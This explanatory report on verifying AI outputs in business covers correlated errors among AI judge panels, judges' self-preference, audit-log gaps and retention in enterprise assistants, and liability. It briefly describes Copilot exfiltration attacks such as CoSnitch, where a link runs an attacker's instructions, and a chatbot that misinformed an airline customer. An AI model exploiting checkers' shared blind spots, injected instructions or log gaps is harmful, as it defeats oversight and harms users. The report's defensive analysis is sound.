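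Kim and colleagues came closer to that question by having the best model from each company grade the other models. An answer counted as right if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted any wrong answer they shared. They underrated stronger models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A checker that can read the contract should do better than a judge answering from memory, but Kim and colleagues' advice to calibrate each pairing of model and judge against known answers applies to both.

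Goel and colleagues studied the same problem in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure of similarity that also includes the probability each model assigns to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues, this work too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Buyers therefore face a trade-off, because a weaker checker would make more mistakes overall, while the strongest one may miss the errors that a strong writer still makes.

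### How many votes nine judges are worth

Some vendors use a panel of checkers, hoping they will correct one another. The idea goes back to Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if voters are each right more often than not and err independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether nine AI judges from seven model families come close to that independence.

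In two of the three datasets, the judges read a pair of sentences and decided whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more likely of two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the answer most of them gave counted as right.

To see what shared errors do to a panel, suppose that each of k judges' errors has variance v and that every pair of judges has correlation r. The variance of the average of their errors is

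(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For n independent judges it would be v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r at 0, nine judges count as nine, and with r at 1 they count as one. On MNLI, the main dataset, Kohli's judges had a mean correlation of 0.391, so

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18.

Adding more judges barely helps. At the same correlation of 0.391, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes and a hundred are equivalent to 2.52. The limit for a panel of any size is 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

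The formula measures redundancy, not quality. Nine people tossing coins would have nine effective votes and no value as checkers, so a firm shouldn't choose a panel based only on its number of effective votes.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

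(Kohli added RewardBench, with its paired answers, as an extra test.)

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong on the same item, so nine matching verdicts from this panel are far weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be. Disagreement is still a useful warning, because the panel's accuracy fell to 63.1% on the 681 items where at least one judge dissented. People who read only those items would see about 90% of the panel's errors, but they would still have to read about two thirds of the material.

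Kohli estimates that panels of people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets, roughly twice as many as the models. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of human labels. The scoring also favours people because it counts the most common human answer as right, which rules out most of the raters being wrong together but not most of the models. The comparison is weak evidence that people err more independently than models do.

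### Testing the result

In the three language datasets, an "error" is an answer that differs from the human majority's, often on a question people disagree about. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, so many are ambiguous. On those, nine models might share a reasonable reading that most people did not choose.

Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The number of effective votes was lower on RewardBench, where every pair has a fixed right answer, than on any of the language datasets. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels changed almost nothing. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

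The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The panel included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Even its newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind what vendors offered by December 2026. Newer models might share fewer mistakes, though Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models tend to share more errors suggests otherwise. Giving one-word verdicts on short sentences is also very different from checking a contract.

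Choosing a judge from a different company made little difference, which is the most useful finding for a firm choosing suppliers. Judges from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60 and GPT-4o and Claude at 0.59.

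Using 2.18 in a risk calculation for a help desk would be a mistake, but a firm can calculate its own figure from labelled outputs. Kohli's estimate stabilised after about 200 items, but the judges were wrong about a third of the time, so those items contained some 65 errors per judge. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, the firm needs far more than 200 to see as many errors.

### When a panel helps

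In earlier work, Verga and colleagues proposed panels in 2024 and, according to Kohli, found that panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets. Kohli says the two results don't conflict because Verga and colleagues compared a panel with the average judge, whereas Kohli compared one with the best judge.

Kohli's figures support this. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, and the panel scored 72.0%, which was 4.5 points above the average but only 0.2 above its best judge. Wu and colleagues also built a council of three models, which clearly beat two of its members but only matched the third. A panel can also be compared with a large judge from outside it, which a small panel may beat on price alone.

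As with that council, the relevant comparison therefore depends on whether the firm already knows which of its checkers is best. The weakest of Kohli's judges scored 64.4%, and a firm that picked it without knowing the judges' scores would have done much worse than the panel.

More sophisticated ways of counting a panel's votes don't correct the mistakes its judges share. Giving more weight to the judges with better records raised Kohli's MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%, and leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points.

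A panel can also flag an output whenever any member objects, which suits a firm that mainly fears missed errors. Suppose the firm adds another checker that, like the existing one, catches 40% of natural errors and raises false alarms on 10% of right summaries. If the two miss errors independently, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the 500, or 180. If their misses have a correlation of 0.391 (borrowed from Kohli to get a sense of scale), both miss

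0.36 + 0.391 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 45%,

or about 227. The extra checker then finds 73 errors that the old one missed, compared with 120 if they were independent. If the false alarms are correlated to the same degree, it also adds about 520 of them. At two minutes a summary, staff would spend nearly 20 hours a month on the extra flags. That may be worth it for contracts but probably isn't for meeting notes.

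### A different kind of model

A checker can be a decision model instead of a chatbot. A decision model reads an output and a list of questions and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two of these, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model marked work such as essays and chatbot replies against a rubric, a list of marking criteria.

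The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, and in most comparisons they were not significantly more accurate. Because decision models work so differently, one might hope that they would also make different mistakes.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by taking each decision model's 84 most confident errors and looking at how the three language models had answered the same cases.

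| Decision model | Language models' verdicts | Same wrong answer | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 252 | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 252 | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected share is based on how often each language model gave that same wrong answer to other work with the same criterion and human mark. It is high because some wrong answers are common. More expensive models from the same three suppliers repeated nearly as many of the errors, 94.8% of Jev's and 79.8% of the Decider's.

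As in Kohli's study, some of the "errors" are debatable. Where several people had marked the work, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. A shared mistake also seemed most likely in these cases, because Jev gave its answers with high confidence. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess was smaller, between 9 and 34 points depending on the material, but it appeared on every set of graded work. Unlike most of Kohli's judges, these were current models, so the problem persists in newer releases.

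This finding matters for cascades, a common money-saving design in which a cheap checker decides the easy cases and passes those it is unsure about to an expensive one. The expensive checker never sees the cheap one's confident mistakes, and here it would usually have repeated them anyway. With the low-priced language models as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers tuned the cut-off on the test data itself. Cascades are therefore reasonable for saving money but poor at finding more errors. Panels that took the middle verdict were not significantly better than the best judge either.

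Shared training is one possible cause. The code that Perplexity released for training the Decider uses an OpenAI model to label some examples, and one of the language models in the study is closely related to that model. The study can't show how much this contributed. A buyer can still ask a vendor whether the checker learned from the writer's outputs, or from labels that a related model supplied.

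### Favouring its own work

A checker may also be lenient towards text from its own model. This self-preference is hard to measure, because a checker that prefers its own answer may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test, which compares how often the checker favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

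Results vary from model to model. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own work higher scores, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B gave its own work lower scores. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference, and the bias was about 8% lower when the names were shown.

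Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that judges' preference for their own work disappeared when they weren't told whose work they were scoring. Labelling work as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

The two results are easier to reconcile given what the judges read. Chae and colleagues had them score selections, which carry no writing style and leave little to recognise. The medical answers were ordinary prose that also made factual claims. A model that has learned a wrong fact will write it and later approve it, even without favouring its own work. Comparing a judge with outside judges can't separate this shared error from favouritism, but a firm with a wrong summary doesn't need to separate them, because it loses the same money either way.

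The bias may also extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave like them. A firm that builds its own checker should hide the writer's name from it, since this costs nothing and removes the label effect, but it shouldn't expect this to remove the rest of the bias.

### Who chooses the checker and who gains from a pass

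The correlations above measure statistical independence, meaning whether the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's. Organisational independence means that the people in charge of the checker are separate from those whose work it checks. A firm can have either without the other. If a separate audit team checks summaries with the same model that wrote them, the team has no reason to hide errors, but the model may miss them. If the contracts team checks its own summaries with an unrelated model and decides how strict that model should be, the model may catch the errors, but the team can make it less strict.

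Suppose the firm judges the head of contracts on how quickly summaries go out, and lets her set the checker's threshold. She raises it until the catch rate falls from 80% to 60% and the false alarm rate from 10% to 4%. The checker now flags 680 summaries a month instead of 1,350. The backlog halves and the monthly report looks better, but missed errors double from 100 to 200. She could do this in good faith, because most of the flags she eliminated were false alarms and nobody has shown her the missed errors.

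A customer can usually spot such arrangements by asking who picked the checker, who can change its threshold, and who benefits when an output passes. For an embedded feature, the answer to all three may be the vendor. Critique's writer and reviewer come from two suppliers, but Microsoft chose both and sells the result. This doesn't imply bad faith, but the customer's own staff should count the errors.

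Banks have dealt with this problem for longer than most firms because they depend on statistical models to decide who gets credit. In the US, the standard text from 2011 was a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. The federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the text in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), but many articles about AI governance still cite the old letter.

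The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", under which objective experts should examine a model critically and have enough knowledge, independence and standing in the organisation to get it changed. Banks should watch for conflicts of interest, such as mismatched incentives between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. But the agencies don't require a separate department. They say the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review", not on how the bank is organised.

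Two other passages apply well to AI checkers. One tells banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on common assumptions, data or methods, which can lead the models to make the same errors. The other says that banks should validate and monitor a vendor's model even when the vendor keeps parts of it secret.

None of this guidance formally applies to a language model that checks another. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same text and said the agencies planned to ask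 for information on banks' use of AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the regulator's new name for what the law calls artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) says in the framework that it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements for banks, though it shows what examiners may ask about.

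A bank that tells its board "our checker complies with SR 11-7" is therefore citing a withdrawn text, and citing its replacement would also be wrong, for a different reason. Any firm can still apply the test of effective challenge. In the contracts example, that means someone outside the head of contracts' reporting line would set the threshold, see the missed errors and have the power to stop the feature.

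### Four sources of independence

A firm that wants a checker to catch what the writer missed can change the model, the evidence, the method or the reader.

| Source of independence | Errors it is most likely to catch | Errors it may still share |
|---|---|---|
| A different model reading the same text | Slips peculiar to the writer's model | Misreadings common to many models; anything missing from the text |
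| Different evidence | Errors from an old, false or incomplete source | Errors that one source copied from the other |
| A fixed rule | Wrong sums, dates and limits | Misread inputs; a mistake in the rule |
| A human | Misunderstandings of what the business meant | Errors the person accepts after reading the AI's answer first |

Kohli and Rao and Callison-Burch changed the model and kept the material the same. Their results show the limits of changing the model but don't measure how much the other three would add. There is still a good argument for trying different evidence before paying for another model. If retrieval never found the amendment to the contract, neither the writer nor a checker given the same extracts receives it, whichever company made the checker. With the whole contract, or its own search of the contract folder, even a checker that uses the writer's model might detect the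 change to 30 days.

The delivery records and purchase orders that software can compare with an invoice are also independent in this sense, because they existed before the AI wrote anything and don't depend on how a language model reads text.

People know things that no document contains, such as that a customer agreed to a shorter notice period by phone. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that something similar affected their model judges, which mostly marked work lower than the human raters did. The raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, people and models seem to differ partly because they have different information, and a firm could reduce that difference by writing down its conventions for the checker.

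A firm can compare all four options on the errors its current checker missed. Suppose staff have found 100 natural errors and the checker missed 60 of them. A candidate model that catches 40% of natural errors overall should catch about 24 of those 60 if its mistakes are unrelated to the current checker's. If it catches only eight, it mostly repeats the current checker's mistakes and isn't worth its price. The firm can then rerun the current checker on the same 60 with the full contracts, and also test a rule and a colleague who hasn't seen the summaries. It should also run each option on a sample of correct summaries, because a checker that flags everything would catch all 60 errors.

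## Keeping records and human review that reveal failures

A firm can rerun its checker on 60 missed errors only if it kept the summaries, the contracts as they stood at the time and the checker's first verdicts. Business software keeps some of these records automatically, in several places and for different lengths of time. The firm has to save the rest itself.

### What it takes to reconstruct an answer

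Suppose a firm discovers in January that it let a contract renew by mistake the previous June. The employee who handled it says Copilot gave her the wrong notice period. To test her claim, an investigator needs records of the user, the request, the documents retrieved, the model and its version, the answer, the tools called, the checker's verdict and the employee's decision.

The list of documents shows whether the model received the amendment that changed the notice period. The text of the summary shows whether it was wrong or the employee misread it. The model version helps the firm find other summaries that may contain the same mistake.

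| Record | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Google Gemini in Workspace | Salesforce Agentforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes | Session, with the user's input |
| Request | ID in the log; text held elsewhere | Type of action; text held elsewhere | Yes |
| Documents retrieved | Yes, with sensitivity labels | In the Drive and Gmail logs | Check the actions and tool calls |
| Model version | Yes | Not listed | Model calls; check for the version |
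| Answer | ID in the log; text held elsewhere | Held elsewhere | Yes |
| Tools called | Plugins | Action and application | Yes |
| Checker verdict | Only flags for suspected attacks | Not listed | Guardrail checks |
| Human decision | Not listed | Not listed | User feedback, if given |

Microsoft logs which files and emails Copilot opened and whether a rule blocked any of them. The log also has fields for the model's name, version and publisher. A firm should check that these are filled in for Researcher, where administrators once had to guess whether the tool had used GPT or Claude. According to TechInformed, Microsoft directs investigators who need the text of prompts and answers to two other tools, Purview eDiscovery and DSPM for AI.

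Google spreads the same information over several logs. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists fields for the user, application, time and type of action, such as summarising an email thread, but none for file names. Those are in the Drive log, to which Google (2024) added Gemini's activity. *Updates to Gmail log events* (Google, 2025) announced an entry for messages that Gemini reads on a user's behalf. An investigator therefore has to match entries across three logs, probably by user and time.

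Agentforce keeps more of the exchange itself. Its session traces include user inputs, agent responses, reasoning steps, model calls and guardrail checks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* explains that the traces are in Data 360, its data platform, which customers must enable before exporting them. Salesforce no longer charges extra for standard traces and dashboards. It collects separate audit data on generative AI only if the customer turns collection on.

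The employee's decision is the hardest record to get from any of these products. A thumbs-up on an answer doesn't show that the employee opened the contract. The firm's own contract system can require reviewers to enter their name, their decision and the clause that supports it.

Keeping every prompt and answer creates another store of confidential text. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opened a file, the other side in a lawsuit may demand that file. A firm could reasonably keep the activity log for everyone, but keep the full text of prompts and answers for longer only where the AI's output affects contracts, payments or customers.

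### How long the records last

Microsoft keeps Copilot's logs for 180 days by default, so by January an investigator can no longer retrieve the log of a request made the previous June. For users with its E5 licence, Microsoft keeps records from Exchange, SharePoint, OneDrive and its login system for a year, but this default doesn't cover Copilot. The longer SharePoint log doesn't fill the gap. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* points out that when Copilot opens a SharePoint file for someone, the access appears as a Copilot interaction and not as an ordinary file access.

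A firm can keep Copilot's records for up to a year by creating a retention policy, which requires an E5 licence or an equivalent add-on. Keeping them for up to ten years requires a further add-on. The licence has to belong to the user whose activity creates the record, so if a firm buys E5 only for its executives, a sales manager's records still expire after 180 days. ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency, warns that neither a new policy nor a new licence is retroactive.

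Google keeps its Gemini, Gmail and Drive logs for six months, and administrators can't change that period. They can export up to 100,000 rows at a time, or 30 million with the investigation tool in Google's higher editions. The search page shows only the last seven days unless the investigator changes the dates.

Google's conversations expire on a different schedule:

| Product | How long Google keeps prompts and answers |
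|---|---|
| Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and similar | 90 days to indefinitely, as the administrator chooses |
| Gemini app, history on | 18 months by default, at most 36 |
| Gemini app, history off | Up to 72 hours |
| Gemini Notebook | Until the session ends |

Users of Gemini in Gmail and Docs can delete their conversations unless an administrator forbids it, according to Google. Since June 2026, customers on certain editions have been able to place legal holds on Gemini app conversations, which preserve them even if the user deletes them (Google, 2026). The holds don't cover Gemini inside Gmail or Docs, so a firm that may need those conversations should stop users from deleting them. Administrators have had comprehensive activity logs for Gemini Notebook only since September 2026 (Google, *Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console*, 2026).

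### The 2025 gap in Copilot's audit log

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who works for the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had opened it. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read documents without leaving the usual trace. It could also happen by accident. Korman found it while testing his own company's software, and concluded that any firm using Copilot at the time probably had an incomplete log. This is his judgement, as he gives no figure for how often it happened.

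Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft the same day. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case tracker still showed that the company was trying to reproduce the problem. Microsoft completed the fix on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros then ran its own test and found the file details in the log.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to assign a CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track publicly known flaws, because customers had nothing to install and the flaw was rated below "critical". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also records the lack of notice, but it attributes the disclosure to Korman, so it adds little independent support. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

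Some customers rely on the log as evidence, so having nothing to install was not a good enough reason to leave them uninformed. If a firm had cleared an employee in July 2025 because the log showed no access to a file, it needed to know that the missing entry didn't prove the employee hadn't opened it. The repair made later entries reliable but did not restore the missing ones.

In September 2025 the security company Datadog reported that Copilot Studio wasn't logging four types of administrative event that Microsoft's documentation said it would. Microsoft fixed the logging for all four by October, but Datadog later found that Copilot Studio was again failing to log two of them consistently.

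A firm can test for such gaps by having an employee ask the assistant about a harmless test file, waiting a day for the log to update, and then looking for the entry. It should run this test every month on each application and agent it depends on, wording the request in several ways.

### What a server-side repair leaves undone

When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, every customer gets the fix at once. But each customer still has to find out whether anyone took its data before the fix.

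| Flaw | Product | Reported to Microsoft | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Audit-log gap | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 4 July 2025 | 17 August 2025 |
| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

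These dates understate how long customers were exposed, because each flaw existed before somebody reported it.

CoSnitch took the longest to repair, about eight months. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* confirms that it affected the consumer version of Copilot, used with personal Microsoft accounts. A prepared link could run an attacker's instructions in the victim's session and take data from services connected to that account. The flaw did not affect a firm's own Copilot, but an employee might have connected a personal Copilot account to a service containing work material, and the firm's Microsoft 365 logs would probably not show it.

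The default log keeps 180 days of records. If a flaw in the business version took as long to fix as CoSnitch did, the log would not reach back to the day someone reported it. On 18 August 2026, 180 days of records went back only to 19 February, about two months after Varonis reported CoSnitch.

Severity scores don't help much in deciding whether to investigate. SearchLeak, the attack that began with one click on a link to Microsoft's own site, has two scores on the 0-to-10 Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives 6.5, while The Hacker News (2026) reports a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

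The two scores differ because of the click. The system adds a number for the harm to a number for how easy the attack is, and rounds up to one decimal place. Microsoft counted the click as something the victim has to do, which makes an attack harder:

3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, rounded up to 6.5.

The change history in CVEfeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that an analysis added on 8 June recorded no user interaction:

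3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5.

The change history shows that the higher score exists, although The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes this. Microsoft's 6.5 seems the better score, because the attack needed a click. Using that score, a firm that investigates only flaws scoring 7 or more would have skipped SearchLeak, even though Microsoft rated it "critical", the top category on its separate scale.

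CoSnitch scored 8.8, with the same values for ease of attack. Microsoft rated it as able to alter data and disrupt the service as well as reveal information. Neither score measures how much any one customer lost.

### Looking back after a disclosure

Microsoft's security team published a playbook in June 2026 for investigating Copilot incidents. Microsoft (2026) recommends starting with who used the AI and when, then finding out what it accessed, and only then interpreting alerts. The full method needs several Microsoft security products, including Sentinel, which smaller firms may not have. A firm can still do much of the work with the audit log alone:

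1. **Save the records.** Export the activity logs and preserve the conversations on the day of the disclosure, before reading any of them. Microsoft published its SearchLeak advisory on 4 June 2026, when 180 days of logs reached back to 6 December. By 15 June, when Varonis explained the attack, they reached back only to 17 December.
2. **Set the period.** It ends with the repair. If nobody knows when the flaw began, start with the oldest record available.
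3. **List the users and agents that could have been affected.** Start with those who can open the most sensitive material. Agents that people can use without signing in need separate attention, because the log may not identify who used them.
4. **List what the assistant opened.** Look for files unrelated to the user's work, and for an outside email opened in the same request as confidential documents.
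5. **Look for traces of the particular attack.** For SearchLeak, Varonis recommended looking for Copilot search links that contained code, and for unusual requests to Bing's image service.
6. **Read the suspicious conversations**, and ask the employee whether she made the request.
7. **Ask the vendor** whether it searched its own servers for the attack, how far back it looked, and whether the search covered this customer.
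8. **Replace any passwords or keys** that the assistant may have exposed, even if the evidence is unclear.

Alerts can flag harmless activity and miss real attacks. Copilot's log has one flag for suspected jailbreaks and another for hostile text in a document. TechInformed reports that Microsoft treats the jailbreak flag as a possible sign of an attack, not confirmation. Microsoft also suggests checking anyone with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, though a heavy user or an automated process can produce that many. An attack that gets past Microsoft's filter may raise no flag, so a search limited to flagged requests could miss attacks like EchoLeak.

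The investigator's report should distinguish between finding no evidence in complete records and having no records to search. For SearchLeak, a firm with default retention settings that began investigating on 15 June could not use its audit log to determine what happened before 17 December.

Microsoft's advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch both say "Exploited: No". This means Microsoft had not identified any exploitation when it published them. The advisories don't explain how it searched. How much reassurance a firm should take from them depends on how likely Microsoft was to notice an attack. Suppose there was a 2% chance that somebody used a flaw against a particular firm. If the vendor would have noticed half of such attacks, its finding none lowers the chance to

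(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98) ≈ 1.0%.

Suppose a firm puts the chance that its data was stolen at 2%, and the vendor then reports finding no theft. The chance falls to 0.1% if the vendor would have noticed 95% of such thefts, but only to 1.9% if it would have noticed 5%. The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows why the firm should ask what the vendor searched. Microsoft's fix for SearchLeak means customers have no update to install, but it doesn't show whether anyone stole data earlier, so The Hacker News went too far in telling readers that customers "have nothing to worry about".

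### Measuring the human reviewers

Many firms rely on a person to approve what the AI produces. Like AI checkers, human reviewers miss some errors and flag some correct outputs. A firm that hasn't measured how often each happens doesn't know how much protection the approval gives.

Reviewers can catch considerably fewer of an AI's mistakes if they see its answer first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

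| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The last column is effectively the reviewers' catch rate. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those cases right. The percentages don't apply to contract summaries, because grading a mammogram takes judgement, while an employee can check a notice period by opening the contract. But they are a good reason not to assume that an expert will notice the AI's mistakes.

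Consider the firm whose checker flags 1,350 of its 10,000 summaries a month. If a reviewer takes three minutes over each,

1,350 × 3 = 4,050 minutes = 67.5 hours,

or nearly two working weeks for one person. If the log shows that she finished in 20 hours, she spent 53 seconds on each summary and can't have opened many contracts.

Of those 1,350 summaries, 400 are wrong. The checker has already passed another 100 wrong ones, so the number of wrong summaries that get through depends on both the checker and the reviewer.

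| Reviewer's catch rate | Errors she catches | Errors that get through, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 100 |
| 90% | 360 | 140 |
| 50% | 200 | 300 |

At 50%, the checker and the reviewer together catch only 40% of the errors, even though every flagged summary has a human approval on record. The 950 false alarms make this worse, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in seven out of ten flagged summaries may start to expect nothing wrong in the next.

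Reviewing only the flagged summaries can also make a decline in the checker look like an improvement in the summaries. Suppose an update halves the checker's catch rate from 80% to 40%. It now flags 1,150 summaries instead of 1,350, so the review takes 57.5 hours instead of 67.5. Even a perfect reviewer finds only 200 errors instead of 400. A manager who sees these figures might conclude that the AI is writing better summaries, even though the checker now passes 300 wrong summaries instead of 100.

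Reviewing a random sample of passed summaries would reveal the change. Reading 200 a month takes another ten hours. The sample should contain about two errors with the old checker and about seven with the worse one. One month's count is noisy, since a sample from the old checker has roughly a one in ten chance of containing no errors. Over three months, the expected totals are about 7 and 20, which are much easier to tell apart.

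The firm should put these 200 into the same queue as the flagged summaries and hide the checker's results. Otherwise the reviewer may skim the ones she knows have passed. For important contracts, she can write down the notice period from the contract before she sees the AI's figure. This takes longer but keeps the AI's answer from influencing hers.

The firm can use the same queue to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Over a quarter, it adds 50 summaries with known errors, tells reviewers that it does this without saying which ones, and removes them before anyone can use them. If reviewers catch 40, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. If the rate is too low, the firm should look at the workload before blaming the reviewers. Cutting the false alarms or allowing five minutes per summary may improve the rate more than another round of training, and the firm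 can check whether the change worked by repeating the test with another 50 summaries.

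## Settling who answers for a failure

A firm that measures how well its checker and reviewers perform will still send some customers wrong answers. Who pays for these errors depends on a few legal rulings and on contracts the firm probably signed before its software had AI features. In the EU, it also depends on rules that mostly don't apply until December 2027.

### One wrong reply and three companies

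Suppose an Irish furniture shop lets the AI feature in its help desk software answer customers' emails. A customer asks how long she would have to return a table. The shop allows 30 days, but the AI tells her 60. A second AI checks the reply against the shop's help pages, finds an old page that still gives 60 days, and approves the reply. She buys the table for €1,200 and tries to return it on day 45. The shop refuses, and she shows them the email.

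| Company | What it controls | What it can know | What it usually disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (deployer) | The help pages; which replies go out unread | What the customer was told and what she lost | The accuracy of automated replies, in its website terms |
| Help desk vendor | Retrieval, the checker, default settings, choice of model | Which page the software retrieved; similar errors at other customers | The accuracy of the output; losses above a cap |
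| Model supplier | The model's training and versions | Its own test results, but not the shop's return policy | The accuracy of the output |

The customer dealt only with the shop, so she will claim against it. The shop can try to recover the money from the vendor, and the vendor from the model supplier, but neither is much at fault for this error, because the model accurately repeated a page that the shop had forgotten to delete. If the model had invented the 60 days, the shop would have a stronger claim, though it would still have to overcome the vendor's disclaimer.

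The retrieval record would show the shop which of these happened.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a very similar dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares that day. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

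Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. In his view, the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

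The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this proved. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms but never produced them, so that defence failed too.

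Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (He made two ten-dollar slips in the arithmetic. His own figures for fares and taxes give damages of C$670.88.)

The decision has limited legal weight. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, which Business Law Today points out is not a court. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, while Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. No software vendor took part in the case. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case doesn't establish that a language model wrote the answer.

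Even so, the furniture shop would be unwise to expect a better result. Air Canada lost even though the same answer linked to the correct policy, so an email footer saying that AI can make mistakes may not help much.

Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, and the airline offered no evidence that it had. A shop with measured error rates and monthly samples could offer those as evidence. But if the samples had shown that its checker missed half the errors, and the shop had left it running, they would help the customer's case more than the shop's.

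### Workday and the liability of vendors

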